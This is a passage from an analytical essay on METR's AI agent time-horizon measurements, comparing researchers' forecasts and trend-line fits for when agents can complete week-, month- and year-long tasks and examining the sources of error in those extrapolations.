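| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.0 h | 4.0 h | 5.0 h | 4.8 h (TH1), 5.3 h (TH1.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6 h | 6.0 h | 7.9 h | 12 h (TH1.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.1 h | 20 h | 31 h | about 40 h (TH2) |

The seven-month line was much too slow, putting a 40-hour horizon in about May 2028, some 20 months after the release of GPT-6 Astra. The four-month line put it around the end of 2026, and the three-and-a-half-month line put it in October 2026. Both dates were also slightly late when measured against Astra's release date, which METR's chart uses.

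Some inflation in the later measurements is plausible, given the estimated human times, but not enough to make the slow line right. If the slow line were right, Astra's true horizon would be about five hours, one-eighth of what METR measured. The lower end of Opus 4.6's interval was already twice the slow line's value for that model.

The data are too noisy to show whether the doubling time is three and a half months or four. The two trend lines differ by a factor of about 1.6 by September 2026, and METR's change from TH1 to TH1.1 alone moved GPT-5's time horizon estimate by nearly that much.

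The measurements are also too noisy to show whether growth is still speeding up. Fits to more recent models give shorter doubling times, as an accelerating trend would. But the horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 40 hours for Astra in seven months, which is 1.7 doublings, or about four months per doubling, with no sign of further acceleration. If Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its interval, the same calculation gives a doubling time of 2.4 months, and if it was at the top, horizons shrank. The data are consistent with either a steady exponential at the recent, faster rate or a mild acceleration.

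### New dates for a month and a year

The dates below come from the waiting-time formula, starting again from 40 hours in November 2026. They are calculated from METR's reported figures and are not METR's own forecasts.

| Target | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |

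Agents have progressed so much in the last 18 months that, even if growth slowed immediately to its old long-term pace, they would reach a month-long horizon more than half a year before late 2028, the start of the window METR gave in March 2025.

The starting date is a little conservative. Counting from Astra's release in September instead of the update in November would make every date two and a half months earlier. An error of a factor of two in the 40-hour figure would move the dates earlier or later by one doubling time (3.6 or 7 months).

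The projected date for year-long tasks is more sensitive to the doubling time than the date for month-long tasks. METR changed its task set in January 2026, which altered its estimate of the doubling time by a fifth. If the 3.6-month figure changed by a similar amount in either direction, agents would reach month-long tasks between May and August 2027 and year-long tasks between April and November 2028.

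A constant pace is an assumption. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November, according to which AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If this is right and the effect grows, time horizons could start doubling faster.

All four dates are for the 50% horizon. If 80% horizons on TH2 lag 50% horizons by as much as they did for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would reach a working month about 9 to 12 months after July 2027, between April and July 2028.

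It may also be hard to tell when the later thresholds have been crossed. TH1.1's measurements became unreliable at roughly half the length of its longest tasks. If the same ratio holds, measuring a 167-hour horizon would require tasks of more than 300 hours, or nearly two working months, and measuring a 2,000-hour horizon would require tasks of about 3,750 hours. A person who started a 3,750-hour task in November 2026 and worked on it full time would finish in the autumn of 2028, after the faster line's date for year-long tasks.

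## Forecasts by individual researchers

METR's fast and slow trend lines give dates for year-long tasks that are 20 months apart, so choosing a single date means deciding how far to trust the recent pace. In 2025 and early 2026, several researchers published forecasts that adjusted the trend by judgment. Most of them gave too much weight to the slow line.

### Two forecasts from the summer of 2025

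Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, revised his expectations in August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. He explained why in a post on Redwood's blog, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). By his count, METR's time horizons had doubled about every 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

Greenblatt had thought growth might be faster still. He had considered a 50% horizon of eight hours possible by August if AI companies scaled up reinforcement learning a lot and their large training runs went well. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. He also suspected that much of the speed-up in 2025 was a one-off jump when o3 came out in April, and that growth since then had been closer to the old rate. So he assumed the horizon would double every 170 days for the next two years or so, and forecast a 50% horizon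 of two working weeks around the start of 2028.

That was too cautious. At 170 days per doubling, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about 11 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. METR measured Astra's horizon at about 40 hours. Even the 135-day pace would have given only 17 hours. METR's changes to its task set explain part of the gap. GPT-5's horizon rose to 3 hours 34 minutes on TH1.1, but doubling every 170 days from there would still have given only about 18 hours. The two-week forecast is still unresolved, but reaching two weeks would take just one more doubling. Counting from METR's November update, that would happen in March 2027 at the current pace, or June 2027 at the old seven-month pace.

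For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, four of whom brought up task horizons as a way to track progress. One of the 25, a research scientist at one of the large AI companies identified only as Participant 1, distrusted METR's data from before 2024 because it is hard to time people accurately on very short tasks. The participant assumed for planning purposes that horizons would double every four months. A 40-hour horizon would then take "maybe" another five doublings, or 20 months, which gives April or May 2027.

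This date was about eight months late, and the doubling pace accounts for only half of the error. Five doublings is roughly right starting from o3's original horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, but GPT-5 was already out, and its horizon was only 4.1 doublings short of 40 hours. At four months each, those doublings would have ended in December 2026.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Later forecasts were mostly of the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the autumn of 2025, Greenblatt wrote that METR's trend pointed to 16 hours for that date, with an 80% horizon of three hours.

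About a dozen METR staff answered an informal poll on the same question late that year. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the best 50% horizon would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours, which implies a median a little above 20 hours. They also gave about a 40% chance that METR would have no comparable figure to report, because it had so few tasks longer than eight hours.

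Ajeya Cotra, known for an influential 2020 model of AI timelines, published her forecast in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, on 14 January 2026. She forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours and a 20th percentile of 15 hours. At her 80th percentile, the horizon would be too long for METR to bound accurately, but probably around 40 hours "in reality".

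She started from Claude Opus 4.5, which then held the record at 4 hours 49 minutes. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the record would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised the figure to 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, made slightly lower forecasts. Around the start of February 2026, traders in *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* put the chance of more than 20 hours at 53%, more than 24 hours at 34%, and more than 40 hours at 14%. Only about 30 people had traded.

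| Forecast | Made | Predicted 50% horizon | METR's 40 hours compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1, four-month doublings | August–September 2025 | 10 hours in September 2026 | 4 times as long |
| Greenblatt, 170-day doublings | August 2025 | 11 hours in September 2026 | 3.5 times |
| Greenblatt, reading of METR's trend | Autumn 2025 | 16 hours at the end of 2026 | 2.5 times |
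| METR staff, implied median | Late 2025 | Just over 20 hours at the end of 2026 | 2 times |
| Cotra, median | January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | 1.7 times |
| Manifold traders, implied median | February 2026 | Just over 20 hours at the end of 2026 | 2 times |

The first two predicted horizons follow from the stated doubling times. The comparison uses the horizon Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, but METR could still publish a longer one before the year ends.

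All six forecasts erred in the same direction, but the errors are not independent because everyone was extrapolating the same chart. Greenblatt's doubling time of 170 days is 5.6 months, and going from Opus 4.5's horizon to 24 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of 5.7 months. Both are about midway between METR's seven-month doubling time and its faster one, and horizons then kept growing at close to the faster pace.

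Recent experience may have made Greenblatt and Cotra more cautious. Greenblatt had just seen agents fall short of the eight hours he had thought possible. Cotra had found that her December 2024 predictions for 2025 were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, though much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

If METR has overestimated the human times for its longest tasks by a factor of two, and Astra's time horizon is actually about 20 hours, then the median forecasts from Cotra and the Manifold traders are nearly right. The pace Greenblatt forecast in August would also look reasonable when measured from GPT-5's TH1.1 figure.

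A second Manifold market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, covered models released by the end of that month. In December 2025 traders thought six to eight hours was the most likely result and gave 16 hours or more a 15% chance. By February they favoured 12 to 16 hours and gave anything longer a 21% chance. GPT-6 Astra came out three days after the cut-off, so the outcome probably depends on Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was likely near or above 16 hours. If so, the traders were too low here as well, though by less.

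Some forecasts expected AI to progress too quickly. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that AI able to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. It gave no intermediate milestones, so Greenblatt worked backwards from the prediction to estimate them, compressing the timeline of the scenario *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length. In his reconstruction, AI would usually succeed at two-week engineering tasks inside an AI company by June 2026, and at tasks that take many months by September.

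Greenblatt guessed that horizons on such internal tasks were half as long as on METR's. If so, Astra's horizon on internal tasks would be about 20 hours, a quarter of what the reconstruction required three months earlier. Greenblatt had expected tasks of nearly a day at the end of 2026, which was too low by a factor of two or three, but a much smaller error than the reconstruction's.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. They advise governments to set observable triggers for revising their assumptions instead of planning around a date. One example is AI that can complete multi-week software projects on its own. METR's November figure is about one week at a 50% success rate, so one more doubling would bring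 it to about two weeks.

### Revisions after Claude Opus 4.6

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), by then working at METR, withdrew her forecast on 5 March, seven weeks after making it. Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate of its time horizon, 12 hours, meant that more than half the growth she had expected by December had already happened.

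She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because the interval around it was so wide. The results on individual tasks persuaded her more. METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated would take a person over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, and doubted that METR would be able to measure one that long.

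Her January forecast was closer to METR's reported figure of 40 hours than the March forecast that replaced it. METR's figure is 1.7 times her January median, while her March guess of 100 hours is 2.5 times METR's figure. But the March guess was about what agents would be able to do at the end of December, whether or not METR had measured it. Extending the 3.6-month doubling time to that date gives 52 hours counting from the November update, or 85 hours counting from Astra's release. Her guess of 100 hours therefore looks somewhat high, though by less than the November figure alone suggests.

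Cotra also gave a reason to expect the length of tasks AI can complete to grow faster beyond a week. People can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the last, but they can split a month-long project and nearly always split projects that take years. She suspected that most long software projects are really "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then handle projects of any size, with some copies acting as managers that hand out work and keep records.

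She thought this probably would not fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. A colleague had suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which is close to one person's time for short tasks but far less for long ones. If that measure is better, METR's horizons, which count one person's hours, should start to grow superexponentially at around this point. The post on Planned Obsolescence concludes that this makes it very hard to put an upper limit on AI's software abilities by the end of 2026.

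In August 2025, Greenblatt argued that tasks lasting a few months require much the same skills as tasks lasting a few years, but that the skills for a task of a day or a week do not carry over to one of several months. He expected the point at which longer tasks stop requiring many new skills to come later for AI than for people. He therefore gave only a 10–15% chance that superexponential growth would double the average pace of progress before agents could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. He reported that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance at about 35%.

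Readers raised two objections to the idea that long tasks are easy once an agent can do the parts. One reader, replying to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, pointed out that an agent may be able to do every part of a task without knowing what the parts are. The other objection is that a two-month doubling time would be hard to sustain, because reinforcement learning needs completed attempts and an AI might need more than two months to finish one attempt at an eight-month task.

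METR's data do not yet show which side is right. Horizons doubled about every four months between Opus 4.6 and Astra, so the upturn Cotra predicted had not appeared by the time horizons reached 40 hours. However, her argument is about tasks that take several weeks, and METR's longest horizon is still about one week.

Greenblatt also changed his mind, mostly in February 2026, and came to expect much faster progress on a narrower class of work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he considered software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. An agent can write its own tests for these tasks and use them to keep improving its work. The tests catch most of its mistakes, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project.

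He tried this with a system of cooperating agents he had built. On two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was poor. On an AI research task that depended more on having good ideas, they made a few days' to just over a week's progress.

From these and other demonstrations, he estimated that the 50% horizon on easily checked tasks was already between a month and several years in March 2026, and he forecast that it would reach years to decades by the end of 2026. The 90% horizon would be far shorter, perhaps hours or days. For this one favourable kind of work, his forecast puts year-long tasks at least 18 months earlier than METR's fast line does.

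METR's tasks can't test that forecast directly, because many of them are harder to check or to improve step by step. Greenblatt thought the horizon on easily checked work was about 20 times METR's, up from the factor of four he had previously expected. Twenty times Astra's 40 hours is 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. A two-year horizon would require a ratio of 100, which he considered plausible. The forecast therefore depends on the ratio having grown during 2026. His evidence for the factor of 20 was also thin. It consisted of his own projects, a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, some cybersecurity results, and results that METR and Epoch AI had yet to publish.

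### The case for a slowdown

While Cotra and Greenblatt were moving towards faster progress, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, argued that the fast pace would soon end. Based on METR's TH1.1 results for models since 2024, it estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months, between four months for the models of 2024–25 and three for those of 2025 alone. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at seven months per doubling. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024, so the change probably wasn't peculiar to METR's tasks.

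The author thought at least one of three things had to be true:

- Models could max out METR's and Epoch's benchmarks without reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board.
- The 3.5-month pace was temporary and would slow significantly in 2026 or 2027.
- AGI would arrive in the late 2020s.

The author's best guess was that horizon growth would slow. Before the speed-up, horizons and training compute had both grown three- to fourfold a year. Horizons then grew faster than compute, probably because companies were scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. While it used little of their compute, they could multiply it quickly without buying many more chips. Once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share, it can grow only about as fast as total compute, and horizons should return to doubling every seven months. The author expected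 this within about a year.

Even with such a slowdown, two years at the fast pace would leave horizons about ten times longer than two years at the slow pace, and they would keep growing from that higher level. If the fast pace instead lasted through 2027, the author expected horizons of about six months by early 2028. One more doubling would bring them to a working year by mid-2028.

METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months came too early to rule out the slowdown. If growth slowed evenly over 2026, from 3.5 months per doubling in January to seven in December, the best horizon in early September would be about 26 hours, starting from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes on TH1.1. With no slowdown it would be about 34 hours. METR's figure of 40 hours is closer to the second projection, but a single change of task set has moved models' horizons by more than the difference between the two projections.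 By the end of 2027 they would differ by at least a factor of four, which METR should be able to detect if it has long enough tasks.

Horizons at the stricter 80% success rate already showed some evidence of a slowdown. One commenter noted that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay on a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2, even though its 50% horizon had jumped ahead. On this reading, reinforcement learning gave horizons a boost that ended around the release of o3, and noise inflated the later 50% figures. METR found that its fitted curve exaggerates the gap between the two horizons, which makes this reading more believable for Opus 4.6, but a 40-hour horizon is harder to explain that way.

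### Month-long tasks at 80% reliability

The 80% horizon matters most in Greenblatt's forecasts because he thought AI might start to speed up AI research substantially once it could do month-long tasks at that reliability. Extending his 170-day doubling time from GPT-5, he projected that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability was four years away, in about August 2029. He gave it a 25% chance of arriving by the start of 2028, which he calculated would require an average doubling time of 96 days.

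A reader later suggested a faster pace to Greenblatt, in which 80% horizons doubled about every 125 days, and calculated that it would lead to a one-month horizon in February 2029. This was the pace up to Opus 4.6, assuming the same slope for every model's curve. The resulting date was only about six months earlier than Greenblatt's, yet he had brought forward his forecast for the full automation of AI research by around two years. Greenblatt replied that he now expected faster progress, more help from AI in AI research, and an earlier start to superexponential growth.

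The February 2029 date seems to be based on a calendar month of about 720 hours. Nearly nine doublings of 125 days fit between the release of Opus 4.6 and February 2029, which would raise an 80% horizon of one to two hours to roughly 440 to 870 hours. Greenblatt's estimate of four years fits a working month of 167 hours. For a working month, the reader's doubling time gives a date between April and August 2028, about a year before Greenblatt's. This range is close to the April to July 2028 implied by METR's November figures, and it makes Greenblatt's 25% chance for the start of 2028 look a little low.

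AI models have probably already reached a nearer threshold, an 80% time horizon of three hours. In April 2026, Manifold's market *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* gave an 86% chance that METR would report an 80% horizon of at least that length during the year. Greenblatt had extrapolated the same length for December. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, and Opus 4.6's was about a twelfth. If Astra's ratio is in that range, its 80% horizon is between three and a half and seven hours. In that case, Greenblatt's extrapolation was too low for the 80% horizon as well, but possibly by very little.

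## A fit of October 2026 with dates for a week, a month and a year

Greenblatt, Cotra and the Manifold traders adjusted METR's trend by judgment, whereas Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) extended it without adjustment in *The Customer Is the Builder*. They drew straight lines through METR's horizons and read off when each line reaches a working day, week, month and year. In this economics paper, they study whether organisations that now buy software will start building it themselves with coding agents. They wanted a rough estimate of when agents could take on larger pieces of that work, and they call the dates an extrapolation rather than a forecast.

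### How they drew the lines

Malo and colleagues plotted the logarithm of frontier models' TH1.1 horizons against their release dates. For both the 50% and the 80% horizons, they fitted one straight line to the models since 2019 and another to those since 2023. On the 2023 line, the 50% horizon doubles every 129 days (95% interval 102 to 154 days), which is sevenfold growth a year. METR's own fit in January had given 131 days for models since 2023, so the new models of early 2026 barely changed the slope.

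The paper came out in October, but its data end with a model released in April. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index had scores for 12 models released in September, including GPT-6 Astra, but Malo and colleagues did not convert them into horizons because the index does not measure task length. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next measurements a month too late to be included in the fit.

Malo and colleagues also followed METR's rule of leaving out any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. This removed the April model, almost certainly Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of 17.4 hours. The 2023 line is at about 11 hours on that date, well below the missing point. The rule is defensible, but leaving out a high point near the end of a rising line flattens it and makes its projected dates slightly too late.

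To estimate the uncertainty, they randomly resampled the models 10,000 times, as METR had in 2025, and refitted the line each time. They reported the 5th to 95th percentiles of the resulting dates.

### The dates

Dates marked "about" are calculated from the spacing of the other dates on the same line.

| Target | 50%, models since 2023 | 50%, models since 2019 | 80%, models since 2023 | 80%, models since 2019 |
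|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day (8 hours) | about February 2026 | about October 2026 | about January 2027 | about March 2028 |
| Week (40 hours) | December 2026 | November 2027 | about December 2027 | about June 2029 |
| Month (167 hours) | September 2027 (band: April 2027 to February 2028) | November 2028 | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Year (2,000 hours) | about December 2028 | about August 2030 | January 2030 | August 2032 |

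The band around September 2027 comes almost entirely from uncertainty about the slope, which matters more the further the line is extended. The 2023 line reaches one hour around January 2025 and needs another 7.4 doublings to reach a month, or 11 to reach a year. If the band widens in proportion to the number of doublings, it grows from 10 months for month-long tasks to about 15 for year-long ones.

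Astra reached about 40 hours in early September, three months ahead of the faster line and more than a year ahead of the slower one. Even if each doubling in task length from there took six months, agents would reach month-long tasks by September 2027. At METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling, they would get there in April 2027, at the start of the band.

Agents would be as late as the slower line projects only if each doubling from Astra onwards took about 13 months, nearly twice METR's old long-term figure. The slower line is a poor guide even to a slowdown, because it averages over seven years and runs far below today's models. If growth fell back to one doubling every seven months, starting from 40 hours, agents would still reach month-long tasks by early 2028.

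For month-long tasks, the 80% dates come a year after the 50% dates on the faster lines and 21 months after them on the slower lines. On its running page of results, METR says the trends at the two success rates are very similar, and it expects the same at higher rates. The faster lines fit this, since the spacing of their dates implies doubling times of about 4.5 months at 80% and 4.2 months at 50%. On the slower lines, the 80% horizon grows noticeably more slowly than the 50% horizon, so the gap between the dates keeps widening.

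The April model had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, already a little more than Greenblatt had extrapolated for the end of 2026. Its 50% horizon was 5.6 times as long, close to the ratio for GPT-5 and well below the ratio of about ten for Claude Opus 4.6. This is some evidence that the 80% horizon is not falling steadily behind the 50% horizon.

Malo and colleagues warn against reading any of these dates as the point when agents could build and maintain a complete product. They studied one attempt, the Craft suite, an open-source project to reimplement Photoshop, Word, Excel and nine other commercial programs. In 12 days of public development, agents and human contributors brought it to 2.6 million lines of code. According to the project's own roadmaps, its programs were then a median of 50% ready for real work.

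### A test on earlier models

Malo and colleagues also tested the method on past data. They fitted a line to the 50% horizons of frontier models from 2023 and 2024, then compared its predictions with the horizons of the next eight frontier models. All eight had longer horizons than predicted, and the median ratio of actual to predicted horizon was 3.6.

GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024, so horizons doubled roughly every six months in that period. At that rate, a factor of 3.6, or 1.85 doublings, takes almost a year, so the old line predicted horizons almost a year too late. All eight models came out within about 14 months of the line's last data, so this error developed quickly.

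Eight misses out of eight is weaker evidence than it seems, because every model is compared with the same line and builds on earlier models. A single change of pace around the start of 2025 could explain all eight. Malo and colleagues do not conclude that progress will keep speeding up, and they note that changes in the mix of tasks may also have affected the trend.

The test does reveal a problem with the band. Resampling the models of 2023 and 2024 reflects only the progress of those two years, so it could hardly have produced the faster pace of 2025. The band around September 2027 has the same limitation. If the new line is also too low by a factor of 3.6, agents will reach month-long tasks around January 2027, three months before the band starts. A miss that large looks unlikely, because task length would have to double about every two months from Astra's level. A smaller miss is already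 visible, since Astra's 40 hours is about 1.7 times the line's value on its release date.

### Errors in the tasks and the human times

The band covers only the uncertainty from which models are in the fit. Malo and colleagues note that it leaves out uncertainty from METR's sample of tasks, which METR had included in its 2025 sensitivity analysis. In its March 2026 review, METR called the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction for a single model. If every model moved by that much, the date for month-long tasks would shift by about four months.

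The human times are noisy too. METR compared different people's times on the same task and concluded that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. It also compared its researchers' estimates with times that people later recorded, and concluded that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

METR's standard analysis treats each of these times as exact. When ErnestScribbler allowed for their uncertainty, the intervals around the models' horizons widened by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

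An error shared by all the tasks matters more. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, moves the dates by five months in either direction on the faster line and about seven on the slower line. On the faster line, the date for month-long tasks could therefore be anywhere from April 2027 to February 2028.

The five-month shift happens to be as large as the published band on either side of September 2027. If the two are independent errors, combining them widens the band to about seven months each way, from February 2027 to April 2028. That is probably too wide, because an error of 2.3 would affect the whole set only if METR's professionals, as a group, were as unrepresentative as one randomly chosen person.

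People often fail METR's tasks, and a task that many of them fail probably takes longer than the successful attempts suggest. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis, which makes the projected dates earlier.

Noise in the human times for the longest tasks has the opposite effect, inflating the strongest models' horizons. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated, and the strongest models get credit for that length. METR tried to correct for this by adding noise to the human times, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR puts little weight on the exact figure because the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. As a simpler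 check, it capped every task at eight hours, which cut recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

| Change | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on the date for month-long tasks (faster line) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error in human times | 2.3 times longer or shorter | 5 months earlier or later |
| Different choice of tasks | Often 2 times longer or shorter | 4 months earlier or later |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% longer | 1.5 to 2.5 months earlier |
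| Removing noise (Opus 4.6) | 36% shorter | Almost 3 months later |
| Capping tasks at 8 hours | 10–15% shorter for recent models | Up to 1 month later |

The corrections for failed attempts and for noise roughly cancel. The last two rows overstate the delay from the change in level alone, because a straight line is fitted to all its models and these corrections mainly affect the newest ones. METR found that noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. But shortening only the newest horizons also makes the line less steep. With Opus 4.6 at 7 hours 38 minutes, the average doubling since GPT-4 takes about 10% longer, at the edge of ErnestScribbler's range. A doubling time 10% longer across the whole faster line would delay month-long tasks by three months and year-long tasks by nearly five.

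### Beyond the longest task

A straight line to 167 hours also assumes that every doubling of task length is equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In the simpler of their two statistical models, an AI's chance of success $p$ on a task of length $t$ is given by

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the AI's ability, $\beta$ is a slope shared by all the AIs, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method amounts to assuming that $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, as long as longer tasks were never easier on average. In their other model, individual tasks and families of similar tasks could also be harder or easier than their length suggests. Both models did better than the straight-line version at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit, on all 12 of the measures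 they used.

Because the curve is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, though, so they count as equal steps when a line is fitted to the logarithm of the horizon.

This has little effect on the recent trend, because the bend mostly changes the estimates for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the different versions give nearly the same estimates. The bend also can't explain the speed-up after 2024. A flat stretch should make horizons grow quickly while models are crossing it and more slowly afterwards, but growth was faster once models had passed 30 minutes.

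*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. A tenfold error would delay the faster 80% date for month-long tasks from September 2028 to late 2029, although the post puts the effect on timelines at no more than about a year. The tenfold figure looks too large, because Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model includes this variation and still gives the strongest AIs almost the same success curves.

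The straight line on METR's chart is probably a straight line in ability. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores to fit on the chart, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than the horizons from their own curve did. A long extrapolation still requires $f$ to turn ability into hours, and the data for $f$ stop at 30 hours.

The faster line reaches 30 hours in late October 2026, so its projections from there to a month or a year lie outside the data. The table shows how its 50% dates change if ability keeps growing steadily but difficulty rises at a different rate beyond 30 hours. The calculation is illustrative, and Nguyen and Fithian did not estimate these slopes.

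| Rise in difficulty per doubling beyond 30 hours | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| Half as steep | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| Unchanged | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| Twice as steep | July 2028 | February 2031 |

For year-long tasks the dates are more than three years apart, against a resampling band of about 15 months.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle for the straight stretch to continue, and there are arguments for a bend in each direction. METR observed in its January note that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most tasks that take people months require collaboration. If agents find collaboration hard, difficulty should rise faster on real month-long jobs. Cotra argues that large projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, which would make difficulty rise more slowly.

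METR's November measurements are the first to include tasks well beyond 30 hours, and the doubling time of 3.6 months gives no sign that difficulty rises faster as tasks approach 40 hours. But METR estimated how long humans take on most tasks in the new set, and if those estimates were too high for long tasks, they would hide a faster rise in difficulty.

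## A projection that assumes slower growth in compute

Malo and colleagues extended METR's trend unchanged, which makes sense only if whatever drives the trend continues. One likely driver is compute, the processing power that AI companies use to train models and run experiments. Companies have multiplied their compute every year since 2019, and at some point they will run short of money, chips or electricity. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how slower compute growth would affect the trend. In its main scenario, agents reach a 50% horizon of one working month in 2033 instead of 2029. The 2033 date is about two years after METR's own window ends.

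### From compute to horizons

The model has two equations. The first says that an agent's horizon depends on training compute and algorithms:

$$Y = F(A \cdot C)$$

$Y$ is the 50% horizon in minutes. $C$ is training compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, so a method that gets the same result with half the FLOP doubles $A$. $F$ can be any smooth function.

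The second equation, which is standard in the economics of growth, says how fast algorithms improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

$E$ is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and $t$ is time in years. $\lambda$ sets how much extra progress more experiments bring, and $\beta$ sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Both are positive. The equation has no term for researchers, human or AI.

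Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. This stays steady only if $A^{\beta}$ grows as fast as $E^{\lambda}$, so in the long run algorithms grow $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as experimental compute. (Whitfill and colleagues ignore the adjustment to this long-run rate, because half of it takes only months.) Putting this into the first equation gives

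$$\frac{d\ln Y}{dt} = \gamma\left(\frac{d\ln C}{dt} + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\frac{d\ln E}{dt}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If a company always splits its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportion, both grow at the same rate as the total, and the equation simplifies to

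$$\frac{d\ln Y}{dt} = c\,\frac{d\ln(C+E)}{dt}, \qquad c = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. In this model, that requires $\gamma$ to have been constant, which makes $F$ a power law. If $\gamma$ remains constant, the growth rate of horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

Suppose compute has been quadrupling every year while horizons doubled every seven months. If the growth rate of compute halves on a logarithmic scale, compute doubles each year instead, and horizons double every 14 months.

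The delay depends on how many doublings of the horizon remain when the slowdown starts. If horizons start at one hour and growth in compute slows after three years, 2.2 doublings remain to reach a working month and 5.8 to reach a working year. Horizons then reach a month 16 months late and a year 41 months late. This is why Whitfill and colleagues find longer delays for longer tasks and for the 80% horizon, which lags behind the 50% horizon.

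### How well the data support a constant return to compute

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether $\gamma$ is constant. Within each family the algorithms are nearly the same and the compute varies, so if $\gamma$ is constant, log horizon plotted against log compute should be a straight line. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

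A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The points levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained its small and large models on the same amount of text, which wastes some of the large models' compute. Correcting for this raised the explained variation to 95%.

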